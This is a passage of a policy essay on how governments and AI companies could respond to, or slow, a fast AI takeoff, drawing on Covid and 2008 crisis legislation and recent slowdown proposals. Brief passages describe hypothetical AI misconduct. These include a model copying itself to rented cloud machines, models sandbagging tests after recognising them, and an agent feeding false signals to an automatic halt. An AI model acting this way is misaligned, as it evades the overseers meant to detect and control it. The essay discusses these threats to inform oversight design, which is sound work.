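Companies act quickly partly because they don't have to persuade anyone else. Aviation divides rule-making, compliance and investigation between separate organisations, but an AI company writes its own thresholds, decides whether its models have crossed them, and can change them afterwards. It also controls most of what outside investigators may publish. Anthropic's dispute with METR over a factor of 2 shows why it matters who decides whether a threshold has been crossed. METR's range of plausible figures extends well above and below 2, so the evidence can't show whether Anthropic has crossed the threshold, and what happens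 depends on the company's own interpretation.

A rule for uncertain cases would leave less room for interpretation. Anthropic followed such a rule in May 2025, when it applied stricter safeguards to Claude Opus 4 because it could not rule out that the model had crossed the company's threshold for helping people make chemical or biological weapons. The same rule for automated research would have covered the models of July 2026, since Anthropic privately thought it plausible that AI had already more than doubled the speed of its research.

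## Can institutions act in weeks when they have prepared in advance?

Governments need agreement from more people than AI companies do, but a few have passed major laws in a crisis almost as quickly as OpenAI and Anthropic changed their test procedures.

### Laws that took days or weeks

On 5 February 2020, COBR, the British government's emergency committee, decided to plan an emergency bill on Covid-19. The Coronavirus Act became law 49 days later, on 25 March, after six days in Parliament. Among other things, it let retired nurses return to work quickly and allowed the Treasury to pay the wages of people who could not work.

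When Covid-19 arrived, the UK government already had a draft emergency law for a flu pandemic. *Tuesday 20th October 2020* (Parallel Parliament, 2020) carries the government's account of Exercise Cygnus, a 2016 flu pandemic rehearsal with more than 950 participants, after which officials drafted the law. The *Pandemic Influenza (Emergency) Bill* (2020) is a version dated 21 January, two weeks before COBR asked for a bill. *Covid-19* (Hammond and Sweeney, 2020), a Cabinet Office memo from March 2020, describes how departments went through the flu draft and checked which clauses the new virus required. Officials had also considered changing pension rules for returning health staff through an ordinary regulation, but the required public consultation could not finish in time, so they put the change in the bill.

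In the United States, Treasury officials began preparing after the investment bank Bear Stearns collapsed in March 2008. Swagel (2009), then a Treasury economist, recalls writing a "break-the-glass" memo with a colleague, Neel Kashkari. It set out four ways to rescue the banks, including buying their bad assets and buying stakes in the banks. The investment bank Lehman Brothers failed on 15 September, and five days later the Treasury sent Congress a three-page request for $700 billion. The House of Representatives rejected the plan on 29 September, and the S&P 500 share index fell almost 9% that day. An amended version became law on 3 October.

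| Measure | Officials start or ask | In force or announced | Days | What already existed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UK Coronavirus Act | 5 February 2020 | 25 March 2020 | 49 | A draft flu bill |
| US powers over Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac | 13 July 2008 | 30 July 2008 | 17 | Proposals the administration had long supported |
| US bank rescue law | 20 September 2008 | 3 October 2008 | 13 | The break-the-glass memo |
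| England's first lockdown rules | 23 March 2020 | 26 March 2020 | 3 | A public health law from 1984 |
| US guarantee for money market funds | 17 September 2008 | 19 September 2008 | 2 | A Treasury emergency fund |

The second premise of the argument from speed, that each round of adjustment takes years, is therefore false as a general rule. But these examples are some of the best-known successes, and they came in crises that nearly everyone could see.

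Both governments acted fastest when they used powers they already had. The Coronavirus Act contained powers to close businesses and ban gatherings, but ministers did not use them in England, according to the Institute for Government's *Coronavirus Act 2020*. They imposed the lockdown through regulations under the 1984 law instead. The US Treasury could guarantee money market funds, in which many people and companies keep cash, without waiting for Congress.

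A good draft doesn't help until legislators agree there is a threat. Swagel and Kashkari had their options ready by April 2008, but nobody at the Treasury thought Congress would approve them while the economy was still growing. The Treasury could not ask for approval until its secretary, Henry Paulson, and the head of the central bank could honestly say the financial system was close to collapse. Swagel thinks that saying so probably frightened people more and deepened the recession.

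Congress did grant one power in advance. In July 2008, when Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac, two companies that backed trillions of dollars of American mortgages, were in trouble, Paulson asked for broad powers over them. He hoped the powers would calm investors and never have to be used. The new law let the companies' regulator put them under government control without consulting Congress, and the regulator did so on 7 September, much sooner than anyone had expected. This is probably the most useful precedent for AI, because legislators passed the power when the danger was serious but not yet certain.

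### What the hurry cost

The British government still acted too late. The UK Covid-19 Inquiry's *Module 2 Report 'In Brief' summary* finds that the lockdown should have begun a week earlier, and cites modelling that this would have prevented about 23,000 deaths in England by July. Ministers had been making Covid-19 regulations under the 1984 law since 10 February, so the delay came from their decisions, not a lack of legal power.

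The UK government also wrote many rules badly. According to the UK Covid-19 Inquiry's *Modules 2, 2A, 2B, 2C*, it once sent the police a new rule 16 minutes before the rule came into force, and it amended its international travel regulations 57 times. *October's coronavirus review findings*, from the Crown Prosecution Service's check of one month's completed cases, found that all 31 prosecutions under the Coronavirus Act had used the wrong charge. By March 2022 ministers had used an urgent procedure 118 times to bring rules into force before Parliament voted on them. One of these rules required people to wear face coverings on public transport, five weeks after the government had first advised it.

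Britain had a general emergency law with stronger safeguards, the Civil Contingencies Act 2004. Regulations under it lapse after seven days unless Parliament approves them, and after 30 days in any case. But officials doubted that an epidemic they had seen coming was urgent enough for the act, and a briefing to the prime minister warned that using it would "signal lack of grip". In *Coronavirus Legislative Responses in the UK*, Moosavian, Walker and Blick criticise the government for neglecting the laws it had and argue that the state "regressed to panic mode". The act's safeguards helped push ministers towards a route with less scrutiny, which partly defeated their purpose. Similarly, an AI emergency law that applied only to unforeseen events might not cover a takeoff, because researchers have predicted one for years.

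The American rescue had different faults. Calomiris and Khan (2015) point out in *An Assessment of TARP Assistance to Financial Institutions* that congressional hearings considered only the Treasury's plan and invited no independent experts with other ideas. The Congressional Oversight Panel (2011) concluded that the programme gave critical support at a moment of great uncertainty and probably cost taxpayers far less than first feared. But the Treasury gave very large banks tens of billions of dollars without requiring them to report how they used it, and a linked programme meant to prevent 3 to 4 million home repossessions was on course to prevent at most 800,000. Some of these mistakes were avoidable. For example, someone could have written a reporting requirement for the banks in April, when the Treasury was drafting its options.

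### Doing the slow work first

Several designs complete the slow steps before a crisis. Each can still fail if its trigger is wrong, someone manipulates the measurement, or the responsible official won't act.

| Design | What must exist beforehand | Wrong trigger | Manipulated measurement | Unwilling official |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Powers delegated to an agency | A law that names the agency and its powers, plus staff and money | The law's definitions leave out the actual danger | A company gives the agency misleading evidence | The agency's head fears a lawsuit or a false alarm |
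| Rule with a measured threshold | An agreed measure, someone independent to take it, and duties already in law | The threshold is too high or tracks the wrong ability | A company keeps its best model out of the tests | Officials argue about the figure to avoid acting on it |
| Automatic halt | A tested mechanism and a rule for restarting | It stops harmless work or misses a new danger | An AI agent feeds it false signals | Operators switch it off after too many false alarms |
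| Standing inspectors | A legal right of entry and people who understand the technology | They inspect only released models | Staff show them a tidied-up version | They defend their own earlier judgements |
| Rehearsed response plan | Named decision-makers, deputies and regular exercises | The exercise covered a different emergency | Early reports understate the problem | Leaders wait for more certainty |

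Delegated powers work best when the law states a goal and leaves the remedy open. The Treasury's three-page request covered only mortgage-related assets. The Congressional Research Service's *The Emergency Economic Stabilization Act and Recent Financial Turmoil* notes that Congress added a second, much wider definition. Within two weeks the Treasury had changed its plan and was using the money to buy shares in banks, which the original wording would not have allowed. Wide powers are also easier to abuse, and the Treasury's request would have stopped courts from reviewing its decisions. Congress removed that clause and added several layers of oversight.

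Leicht doubts that anyone can usefully write policy for superintelligence yet, because nobody knows enough about the systems or the governments that will face them. He would rather protect governments' general ability to make good decisions. Covid-19 partly supports him. Britain's flu plans did not cover a virus that spreads through people without symptoms, and Exercise Cygnus did not cover how to stop a disease from spreading widely. But the flu bill still saved weeks, and the 1984 law worked against a virus that was unknown when Parliament passed it. Legislators could probably write general powers now, such as powers to enter a company, obtain its records and stop a particular use of a model, and leave the technical requirements until later.

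A threshold is much weaker if it only prompts a discussion. In 2020 the Welsh government published indicators it would watch to decide whether to bring back restrictions. These informed the advice to ministers, who were told on 5 October that Wales needed further restrictions, but the short lockdown did not begin until 23 October.

Thresholds can also measure the wrong thing. In July 2008 the regulator of Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac declared that both had enough capital, but the legal definition of capital included tax benefits that would be worth something only if the companies became profitable again. A Morgan Stanley team then examined the books and judged both companies deeply insolvent. Treasury staff were amazed to find that the companies seemed to have made accounting choices that hid their problems. Even then, Swagel recalls, the regulator's examiners took some time to accept that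 firms they had overseen for years had gone so wrong. Government inspectors stationed at a frontier AI developer could be similarly slow to accept that something had gone wrong there. One remedy is to move inspectors regularly, as the US nuclear regulator does with those it stations at power plants.

American stock exchanges automatically stop trading for 15 minutes if the S&P 500 falls 7% below the previous day's close, and again at 13%. At 20% they close for the day. The rule worked as intended four times in March 2020. China introduced a similar rule in January 2016, with a pause at 5% and a close for the day at 7%. The limits were so close together that investors probably rushed to sell before the market shut. On 7 January trading ended within half an hour of opening, and regulators suspended the rule that night, after four days of trading. An AI company's automatic halt could also change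 behaviour for the worse if, for example, researchers split a large experiment into small ones to stay below the limit.

Governments have begun to write response plans for AI. China's national emergency plan of February 2025 lists AI security incidents alongside earthquakes and epidemics, according to *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025). *Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* (2026) judges countries partly on whether their plans cover AI, whether they have held exercises with AI scenarios, and whether their agencies have agreed how to work together. These are sensible tests, but a country could pass them all and still have a plan that fails in a real emergency. *Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA* (2025) suggests that companies share their analyses of how things could go wrong, so that officials can rehearse more realistic cases.

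*Capability-Based Planning for AI Crisis Preparedness* (Mengesha, Collins and colleagues, 2026) gives an example of a scenario that a government could use straight away. An unreleased model copies itself to rented cloud computers, and officials have to say who would detect this, which agency would take charge, and what legal power would let the agency make the cloud provider shut the machines down. In a small pilot, Mengesha and colleagues rated 13 of the 65 government abilities on their list against a range of scenarios. Some loss-of-control scenarios needed as many as 12 of the 13, with no substitute for any of them, so a single gap could ruin the whole response. The ratings came from very few people, and the paper doesn't rely on the exact numbers.

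### Thirty days after a threshold

Suppose a legislature wants a rule that applies once a developer's AI research has sped up by a certain factor. The obvious factor is 2, as in Anthropic's own threshold. The law would set the baseline in advance, perhaps using the same period as METR. New companies would need a different test because they have no past pace to compare against.

A public measurement office would calculate the figure every month, using scores for both internal and public models. The office must already be running when somebody raises an alarm, since METR's assessment of Anthropic took eleven weeks. The law should probably apply whether or not AI caused the acceleration, because METR and its critics still disagree about the cause and a fast-moving developer needs watching either way.

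The rule would need two stages to handle uncertainty, because METR's main estimate for Anthropic was slightly below 2 but its range extended well above 2. If the range includes 2, the developer has to keep all its records and let inspectors see everything. If the main estimate reaches 2, the developer also needs approval before its researchers can use a more capable internal model. METR's figures would have triggered only the first stage. In the timetable below, the main estimate is 2.1, so both stages apply.

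| Day | What happens | Where it could stall |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The measurement office sends its figure to the developer, the regulator and a committee of legislators at the same time. Record-keeping and full access for inspectors start automatically. | The office decides to wait for another month of data |
| 2–3 | Inspectors list every internal model, who uses it and for what. | The developer says that some models are too secret to show |
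| 4–7 | The developer can object. A second team recalculates the figure from the original scores. | The two teams make different assumptions and disagree |
| 8 | The approval requirement starts, unless the regulator's head publishes signed reasons for stopping it. | The head gives in to political pressure, or a court suspends the requirement |
| 9–14 | The developer submits a safety case for each model its researchers use. | It sends more pages than anyone can read |
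| 15–21 | Inspectors test the developer's claims, read logs and interview staff. | Employees are afraid to speak |
| 22–28 | The regulator publishes a summary and gives the committee the full evidence. Legislators also hear from the developer and from independent experts. | The developer demands heavy redactions |
| 29 | Legislators vote to keep, change or end the approval requirement. | They are on holiday, or too divided to decide |
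| 30 | The office publishes a new figure, and the regulator decides on any models awaiting approval. | The new figure is 1.95, and the developer says the rule no longer applies |

Two of the deadlines come from the UK Covid-19 Inquiry, which recommended that legislators vote on urgent rules within 21 days of their taking effect and that such rules expire after about two months. The second deadline would keep rules triggered by mistake from binding a company indefinitely.

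Day 8 matters most because the requirement takes effect if the official does nothing, whereas in most systems inaction leaves a company free to carry on. Anyone who wants to stop the requirement has to give a reason in public. This makes it harder to avoid a decision, but a flawed measurement could hold up harmless research. The law could reduce arguments near the threshold by ending the requirement only after the figure has stayed below, for example, 1.7 for three months.

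The developer could also try to influence the figure by delaying tests of its best model or tuning its older models less carefully for the tests. Inspectors could catch some of this by comparing the tested models with those that researchers actually use. They would find it harder to catch a model that recognised a test and did badly on purpose. Mengesha and colleagues warn that disagreement over whether someone has crossed a threshold can block action, as they say it has in climate negotiations. The rule therefore has to specify in advance whose figure counts until the disagreement is resolved.

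If the developer's AI doubles in capability every four months, it will become about 19% more capable during these 30 days. If it doubles every month, it will be twice as capable by the time the legislators vote. Acting within a month is therefore fast enough for most of the takeoffs that forecasters describe, but not for the fastest.

### When technology speeds up and people don't

In their Forethought essay, MacAskill and Moorhouse call this problem asymmetric acceleration. If all of history ran ten times as fast, the same events would just happen sooner. But AI may speed up research much more than human thought, conversation and learning, which would leave people less time to understand each new development. They compare this to living through all the technological change from 1925 to 2025 while awake for only one hour and forty minutes a day.

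They also imagine the Cuban missile crisis at ten times the speed, so that it lasts 31 hours instead of 13 days. Robert F. Kennedy, who took part in the negotiations, wrote that a decision within 24 hours would probably have been "quite different and filled with far more risks".

Fixed schedules cause a similar problem. The US medicines regulator has to announce advisory committee meetings at least 15 days ahead. In 2020 the meeting on Pfizer's Covid-19 vaccine took place almost a month after the company announced its trial results, possibly because of this requirement.

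AI could speed up governments too, though not every part of their work. Suppose a rule takes eight months of analysis and drafting, then sixteen months of consultation, negotiation and votes. If AI makes the analysis and drafting ten times as fast, the total falls only from 24 months to almost 17. If the government completes the draft and the consultation before an emergency, it may need only a few weeks for the final debate and vote.

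The American laws of 2008 suggest that drafting is often a small part of the delay. The first version of the bank rescue was three pages long. Congress spent most of the next 13 days arguing about limits on executives' pay and what taxpayers should get in return, and recovering from the failed vote. Earlier that year, the Treasury's negotiators reported one morning that a deal on tax rebates might be weeks away, then agreed the details with House leaders that evening. Swagel attributes the speed of the rebate law partly to the administration's promise not to fight for its preferred kind of tax cut. AI could search for terms that both sides might accept, and Forethought wants people to build and test such tools now, but somebody with authority would still have to make concessions.

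AI is better used for monitoring. It could read a developer's logs continuously and point inspectors to the few pages that matter. In Anthropic's risk report, Claude reviewed an assessment of Claude. A regulator could avoid that conflict of interest by using a rival's model or an older one and having people check samples of the results.

Consent is much harder to hurry. An AI system could summarise ten thousand replies to a consultation in minutes, but the people replying still need time to read the proposal, discuss it and make up their minds. If they let AI write their replies, officials will learn less about what they want. Speed can also make a rule less legitimate. Liberty, a British civil rights group, told the Covid-19 inquiry that emergency rule-making had eroded normal democratic processes, and even government lawyers and police struggled to follow the resulting rules. People may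 accept a hurried rule for a few weeks if they know that it will expire and that their representatives can reject it.

AI may therefore help governments most before a crisis begins. Mengesha and colleagues had only enough working hours to rate 13 abilities, and they have started testing whether language models can help. A government could have AI draft responses to hundreds of scenarios, but ministers would still need to choose among the drafts, and those who must act would still need to practise.

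## Can institutions slow a takeoff instead of keeping up with it?

Preparation shortens the time an institution takes to respond, while a deliberate slowdown reduces how far AI advances in that time. Suppose a rule takes a year to come into force and AI capability doubles every four months. AI then becomes eight times as capable before the rule takes effect. If the government halves the delay, AI becomes only 2.8 times as capable. The result is the same if AI companies instead take eight months over each doubling.

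### Which parts of the speed people choose

*What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) lists several factors that can slow a takeoff without anyone intervening. Researchers use up the easy ideas, internet text will probably grow too slowly to sustain even today's pace after 2028, and training a leading model can take three months or more. People can't choose how hard the next discovery will be, but they do decide how many chips to use for AI research, whether AI may do that research, and how hard to race.

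How much research AI can do depends heavily on the number of chips. Chan and colleagues estimate that OpenAI's chips alone can generate about 10^13 tokens (fragments of text) a day, and that an AI agent uses about 500,000 tokens on a task that would take a researcher a working day. Once AI matches expert researchers with the same computing per task as today, those chips could do the work of about 20 million of them. That estimate could be ten times too high or too low, which gives a range of 2 million to 200 million. Leading companies now employ thousands of researchers. If a rule left only 5% of the chips for AI research, they could still do the work of 100,000 to 10 million researchers.

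Cotra's formula is crude, but it suggests that limits on chips would also become more effective as AI takes over research. In the formula, the speed of algorithmic progress is proportional to the square root of the product of labour and experiment compute. While people supply the labour, cutting a company's research chips to a tenth slows progress to about a third of its old speed. Once AI supplies all the labour, the same cut reduces both labour and compute to a tenth, so progress slows to a tenth.

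Companies also choose whether to let a new model help build its successor. They have a strong reason to allow it if they expect their rivals to do so, so a rule binding all of them could achieve more than restraint by a single company.

### The GovAI paper

GovAI, which researches AI governance, published the paper by Chan and colleagues on 28 September 2026. Its 22 authors include Jakub Pachocki of OpenAI, Jack Clark of Anthropic, and Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, who helped found modern AI.

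They estimate that after full automation, each doubling of software quality might take about 76% as long as the one before. If the first took 4.5 months, progress would be ten times as fast as today after about 17 months. This estimate ignores shortages of chips and data. It also depends on r, which measures whether AI research can keep accelerating itself. The central estimates of r for three areas of AI research run from 1.2 to 1.9, but for two of the areas the plausible range extends below 1, where progress would slow down.

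Chan and colleagues want governments to prepare now and activate measures as evidence arrives. Their recommendations fall into three groups: visibility, steering and constraint, and preparation for the effects.

Governments and outside auditors would learn about companies' internal AI research mainly through compulsory reports. Companies would disclose how they divide research spending among staff, chips for experiments and chips that run AI researchers, which outsiders need to know to estimate r. They would also report the share of research contributions that AI produces, how they decide to use AI researchers more widely, and any incidents with internal models. Existing laws either cover internal research poorly or don't specify which figures to report.

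Governments could also require independent tests before internal use, or place auditors inside companies. METR's staff already work inside Anthropic, but only because Anthropic agreed. Chan and colleagues point instead to agencies with legal powers, such as the US nuclear regulator and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, which supervises national banks.

The proposals for steering and constraint go much further. Governments could make continued development conditional on good monitoring, wider consultation or a cap on how much capability may rise in a given period. GovAI's *What If Automating AI R&D Triggers an Intelligence Explosion?*, a summary of the paper, calls such a cap a "speed limit". Governments could also oversee data centres, prepare to pause particular research jobs, and require some tests to run on networks with no outside connection. They could use tax breaks and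 prizes to direct AI towards safety research or neglected diseases. To reduce the risk of war, countries could share incident reports, rehearse an intelligence explosion in war games and develop tools to verify that others are keeping an agreement.

The last group of measures deals with whatever a slowdown doesn't prevent. It includes emergency plans, AI tools for government, legal limits on how officials use AI, and AI good enough for citizens and civil society to detect and contest abuses. Some defences need an especially early start. For example, AI might speed up the design of both viruses and vaccines, but a virus spreads by itself, while people have to manufacture and distribute a vaccine.

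The paper does not set a number for the speed limit or choose an agency to enforce it, but the form of the limit matters. In the earlier accelerating series, the first doubling takes four months and each later one takes 0.8 times as long as the one before, so ten doublings take about 18 months. The next table compares two ways of stretching those ten doublings to 40 months.

| Months, rounded | First five doublings | Last five doublings | Total |
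|---|---|---|---|
| No slowdown | 13 | 4 | 18 |
| No doubling may take less than four months | 20 | 20 | 40 |
| Every doubling takes 2.24 times as long | 30 | 10 | 40 |

A speed limit gives people twice as long with the most capable systems. But enforcing it month by month would require a much quicker and more precise measure of capability than METR's estimate for Anthropic. A rule that slows everything by the same proportion, such as a cap on research chips, is easier to check but gives people most of the extra time early, when they need it less.

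### Four ways to slow the American companies

The AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* is much more specific. The group wrote it in about a week, after more than a thousand AI company employees signed the July letter asking for tools to slow AI development. The group calls its ideas tentative and assumes that the federal government would enforce them, mostly through auditors with wide access inside the companies.

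| Rule | Main weakness |
|---|---|
| A temporary pause, in which all of a company's chips serve outside customers | Companies could stockpile training data beforehand, and staff could still make models cheaper to run |
| At least 70% of chips serve outside customers and 25% do published safety research | A customer could produce training data for the company |
| Only models that finished training at least nine months ago may do AI research | Auditors have to decide what counts as AI research |
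| A cap on each company's risk of causing an existential catastrophe, as judged by independent assessors | Companies would press the assessors to give low estimates |

The safety share would be hard to enforce because regulators can't easily tell safety research from research that makes models more capable, so the rule would make companies publish the code and results, with a few exceptions. A company that used its safety chips to improve its models would then pay the whole cost and share the benefit with its rivals. But if companies had to publish too much, they might keep their best methods out of their safety research, making that research less relevant. The AI Futures Project therefore suggests starting at about 5% and raising the share if the arrangement works.

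The nine-month rule has the advantage of slowing a fast takeoff more than a slow one. If capability doubles every four months, the models doing research would be about five times less capable than the newest ones. If it doubles every month, they would be 512 times less capable. People who doubt that AI can speed up its own development might accept the rule, since they would expect to lose little by it. The public could also use a model before the company's own researchers did, which is the reverse of the usual order.

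The risk cap comes closest to what people care about, because a company could go faster when it had good evidence of safety. The AI Futures Project's example allows each company about a 1% chance per month of irreversible AI takeover. For three companies over 17 months, that adds up to a total risk of about 40%, which is lower than the 75% the example gives if nobody slows down but still terrifying. The group chose these numbers for illustration and is highly uncertain about the real ones. For comparison, it says the FAA allows at most a one-in-a-billion chance of catastrophic failure per flight hour.

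The group agreed that the government should test moderate versions of a slowdown right away, but disagreed about whether to start an aggressive one immediately. They were confident that an aggressive slowdown should begin once companies would rather lose their human programmers than their AI. The group's forecasts have since moved earlier, which strengthens the case for starting soon.

### A deal between the United States and China

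The AI Futures Project's *AI 2040* describes a much larger slowdown, in which the United States and China delay superintelligence until 2040 when it would otherwise have arrived in 2030. Scott Alexander, who wrote parts of the scenario, explains in Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* how two governments that don't trust each other could manage this. They would take joint control of new AI chips, trace the existing ones and move them all to data centres that both sides could inspect. A ceiling on capability would rise at the same rate in both countries, then stop for some years at about the level of the best human experts while researchers worked on alignment.

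The plan relies on openness as well as inspection. Cotra (2026) explains in *Total research transparency would be nice* that everyone could see roughly anything one AI researcher could see. Governments could then object to a particular experiment or method and agree to ban it. Alexander estimates that the inspection technology would take one or two years to prepare. Kokotajlo gave Plan A odds of only 5% to 20% in an 80,000 Hours interview summarised by Rodriguez and Cox (2026).

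*AI 2040* would still allow AI to improve substantially in the 2030s. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) proposes stricter limits. A coalition led by the same two countries would halt dangerous advances and cap the number of calculations used in training, while people kept access to existing safe systems.

### Bills and declarations

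US senator Bernie Sanders and representative Greg Casar introduced a bill in September. Their summary, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, describes a permanent ban on superintelligence, a pause on advanced AI until a new federal department has written rules, and possible penalties of up to 20 years in prison for individuals and dissolution for companies. In *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence*, Cappelletti (2026) reports that several AI company employees backed the bill, but that it was unlikely to pass the Republican-controlled Congress and that President Trump had resisted calls for more oversight.

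The Democrats then won the midterm elections. According to Reason's *Bernie Sanders' 'Superintelligence' Ban Would Criminalize Today's AI...* (2026), Casar called a narrower ban on recursive self-improvement, in which AI builds better AI, a priority for the next Congress. Such a ban would target the feedback loop, so it could start to slow a takeoff before anyone had built a superintelligent system.

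Governments outside the United States have mostly made declarations. The Next Web reports that on 9 November six countries, including France and Canada, and ten companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft, signed the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security. They promised outside testing "where appropriate" and said they would share alerts about serious incidents. Two weeks later, UN Secretary-General António Guterres asked countries to agree within a year on a global framework for managing AI risks, with independent oversight (Al Jazeera, *UN chief calls for world to agree on AI oversight within a year*, 2026).

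| Proposal | What it requires | Who could enforce it | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GovAI paper | Reports, auditors, possibly a speed limit | National governments | Recommendations |
| AI Futures Project's US rules | Limits on chips, models or risk | Federal government, perhaps with new powers from Congress | Tentative proposals |
| *AI 2040* | Joint control of chips and a shared ceiling on capability | The US and China, each inspecting the other | A scenario and recommendation |
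| Sanders–Casar bill | A ban on superintelligence and a pause on advanced AI | A new federal department and the courts | Introduced but not law |
| Casar's narrower ban | No recursive self-improvement | Federal government, if Congress passes it | A stated priority for the next Congress |
| Paris Call | Some outside testing and incident alerts | Only the signatories themselves | Signed, without the US, China, Google or Meta |
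| UN target | A global framework with independent oversight | Depends on what countries agree | Requested for November 2027 |

Neither declaration would slow a takeoff by itself. The Paris Call has no deadlines or common limits on risk. If capability doubles every four months, AI will be eight times as capable at the end of the UN's year as at the start.

### Would rivals simply overtake?

The most common objection to slowing down is that a careful country or company would lose to a less careful one. *How could the US and China verifiably slow AI?* (josefely, 2026) argues for this reason that a one-sided slowdown doesn't work, and reviews ways to verify a joint one. The AI Futures Project disagrees in part. It puts the US lead at about four to eight months, but thinks China would need about a year to catch up if American companies stopped, because Chinese companies learn a lot by training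 on the outputs of American models and using American algorithms. The US could speed up again if China got close. American companies are also poorly protected against foreign spies, so if they race, China might steal a powerful model almost as soon as they build it.

This is a good argument for a slowdown of several months, but a weak one for a longer slowdown by the US alone. Even the one-year figure is an estimate by supporters of a slowdown. The objection is much easier to answer when the competition is between American companies, since a federal rule could bind them all. Anthropic's argument for dropping its promise to pause wouldn't apply if its rivals had to stop too.

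A binding rule has to be hard to evade in secret. Alexander reports that the AI Futures Project expects to trace 98.5% of existing chips, and calculates that a country would need more than a decade to start an intelligence explosion with the rest. That calculation depends on how fast algorithms improve. If they kept becoming three times as efficient each year, then after about four years the untraced 1.5% could do what all of today's chips can do now. *AI 2040* therefore proposes slowing research on algorithms as well.

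One critic in the online discussion of the AI Futures Project's *AI 2040* thinks inspecting data centres isn't enough. He expects researchers to find and publish a method that makes AI superhuman even on modest hardware, so he wants criminal penalties for spreading such knowledge. Kokotajlo replied that limits on speech would make it harder for the public to judge the risks. Another participant pointed out that if only the US and Chinese governments knew the method, each could secretly use it. If such a method exists, neither openness nor secrecy removes the danger, and inspecting data centres can only delay it.

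A company could also evade the rules by training its models to seem less capable on tests than they are. The AI Futures Project thinks auditors could detect this by training the models further on research tasks and searching company records for signs of deliberate underperformance. Auditors would have less to search for under a rule about chips, since they could check directly what the chips were doing.

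### What a slowdown costs, and who gains power

Slowing AI could also delay cures. Alexander takes this seriously because he generally thinks that blocking technology is a terrible bet, and because delay would leave people exposed to nuclear war and engineered pandemics for longer. He answers that even a slowed AI programme could cure cancer by 2035. That is optimistic, but the objection is weaker against short delays, since a pause of a few months would do much less harm than a ban lasting decades, and governments could still use existing models for medicine in the meantime.

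A government that can stop AI research can also abuse that power. Chan and colleagues warn that it might slow every company except a favourite. The AI Futures Project thinks simple numerical rules are less open to this kind of abuse than a cap on risk. If every company must give 70% of its chips to outside customers, a regulator who ignores a breach leaves fairly clear evidence of favouritism. Bias is much harder to prove when an assessor judges one company's risk at 0.9% and another's at 1.1%. So a cap on risk is probably the most dangerous rule if regulators are dishonest, even though it is the best one if they are honest. A year-long slowdown by one government would also concentrate power less than a regime in which two governments controlled nearly all the world's AI chips until 2040.

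Any rule also has to define what it limits, which is difficult. The Sanders–Casar summary defines superintelligence partly as AI that matches or exceeds human abilities "across a broad range of domains or tasks", and includes systems that someone could easily modify to reach that level. Some existing models might meet that definition, as Reason's headline implies. A ban on recursive self-improvement is no easier to draft, because AI already writes most of the leading companies' code. *Bare Minimum Mitigations for Autonomous AI Development* (2025) discusses a red line suggested by an international group of scientists, under which no AI could improve itself or other AI without explicit human approval and help. It notes that the criteria for meaningful approval are unclear. An engineer who clicks "accept" on a thousand changes a day has approved them in some sense, but perhaps not a meaningful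 one.

Forethought's *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, by the philosopher Toby Ord, suggests that limits could instead apply to monthly capability gains, particular levels of capability or some approaches to self-improvement. The AI Futures Project's nine-month rule avoids much of the difficulty because auditors can look up when a model finished training. They would still have to decide whether a task counted as AI research, but that is easier than deciding whether a system is superintelligent.

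### Slowing down before there is a law

Asking institutions to slow a takeoff looks circular, since people want a slowdown because institutions are slow. The main obstacle, at least in the United States, is turning public support into rules in time rather than winning that support. josefely cites an October poll in which 64% of US adults said AI was developing too fast. Whether the rules can come in time depends on who would have to agree.

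A single company needs nobody's permission to adopt the nine-month rule or publish how it divides its chips, so it could do either within days. OpenAI's short pauses show that halting is possible. Competition would limit how long a company kept to a rule that put it at a disadvantage, so companies should start with steps that sacrifice less, such as publishing a small share of chips for safety and giving METR their chip figures. If several companies adopted the same rule and let the same auditors check it, each would have less to fear from the others. The AI Futures Project thinks such agreements are plausible but fragile, since one defector could restart the race.

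A state would need longer. California took a year to introduce and apply SB 53, so a similar bill introduced in January 2027 would apply from January 2028, which could be too late. But developers already send the state regular summaries of the risks from internal models. Legislators could extend that duty to the figures Chan and colleagues want, including AI's share of research, and in an emergency might do so in less than a year. They could later add a slowdown triggered by a threshold, once officials had seen enough reports to choose one. The AI Futures Project thinks state enforcement might be enough for some of its stronger rules.

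The federal government could move faster than a state if the president wanted to. The AI Futures Project says it could already require a slowdown with little preparation, although some versions might need Congress. While the president resists, officials and companies can still do work that would be useful under several policies. *How Should the US Prepare for Increasingly Automated AI R&D?* (Fist, Khan and colleagues, 2026) proposes 23 such "low-regret" measures. One is to use the existing US dialogue on AI with China to write joint guidelines and prepare verification methods. Another is for countries with national AI institutes to build the technical skills together. Fist, Khan and colleagues think it is unclear how much automated research will speed up AI, so they chose measures that don't depend on the answer.

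The governments behind the Paris Call could act without waiting for the United States or China. They could replace "where appropriate" with a fixed list of tests and set a deadline for incident alerts. OpenAI and Anthropic have both signed, so even a small group of governments could influence two of the leading developers, though it would have little influence over developers that did not sign.

An agreement between the US and China would take longest, but the slowest technical work, building tools to verify compliance, can start before there is one. The AI Futures Project thinks that if the two countries needed a sudden halt before these tools were ready, each might have to shut down most of its AI chips temporarily. With the tools, they could keep the chips running for hospitals and other customers while each checked that the other had stopped its frontier research.

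## How should safety effort be divided when the speed of takeoff is unknown?

Preparing a slowdown, drafting an emergency law and building a better monitor all take people, and few people do this work. The foundation director described earlier, who has money for ten salaries, has to choose whom to hire before anyone can tell her whether the takeoff will last months or decades.

### Two views of the safety researcher's job

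In 2022 Buck Shlegeris, of the safety organisation Redwood Research, argued that takeoff speed changes how people worried about an AI catastrophe should see their job. If takeoff is fast, the danger never becomes much more obvious than it was beforehand, so few others will work on it. The people who are already worried will do most of the alignment research, and their job is to answer technical questions.

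If takeoff is slow, many alignment problems will show up first in weaker commercial systems, and companies will put large teams on them. People who worried about these problems early will then have to predict which ones those teams will neglect. Shlegeris once thought only specialists would contribute some techniques, such as using current models to help judge a new model's answers, but he came to expect companies to adopt simple versions of them.

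On this view, paying someone to fix a fault that annoys paying customers achieves little in a slow takeoff, because a company would have hired someone to fix it anyway, so the money does more good when spent on faults that customers never notice. To tell the two kinds of fault apart, the director has to predict how companies and regulators will behave, which is closer to sociology than to engineering.

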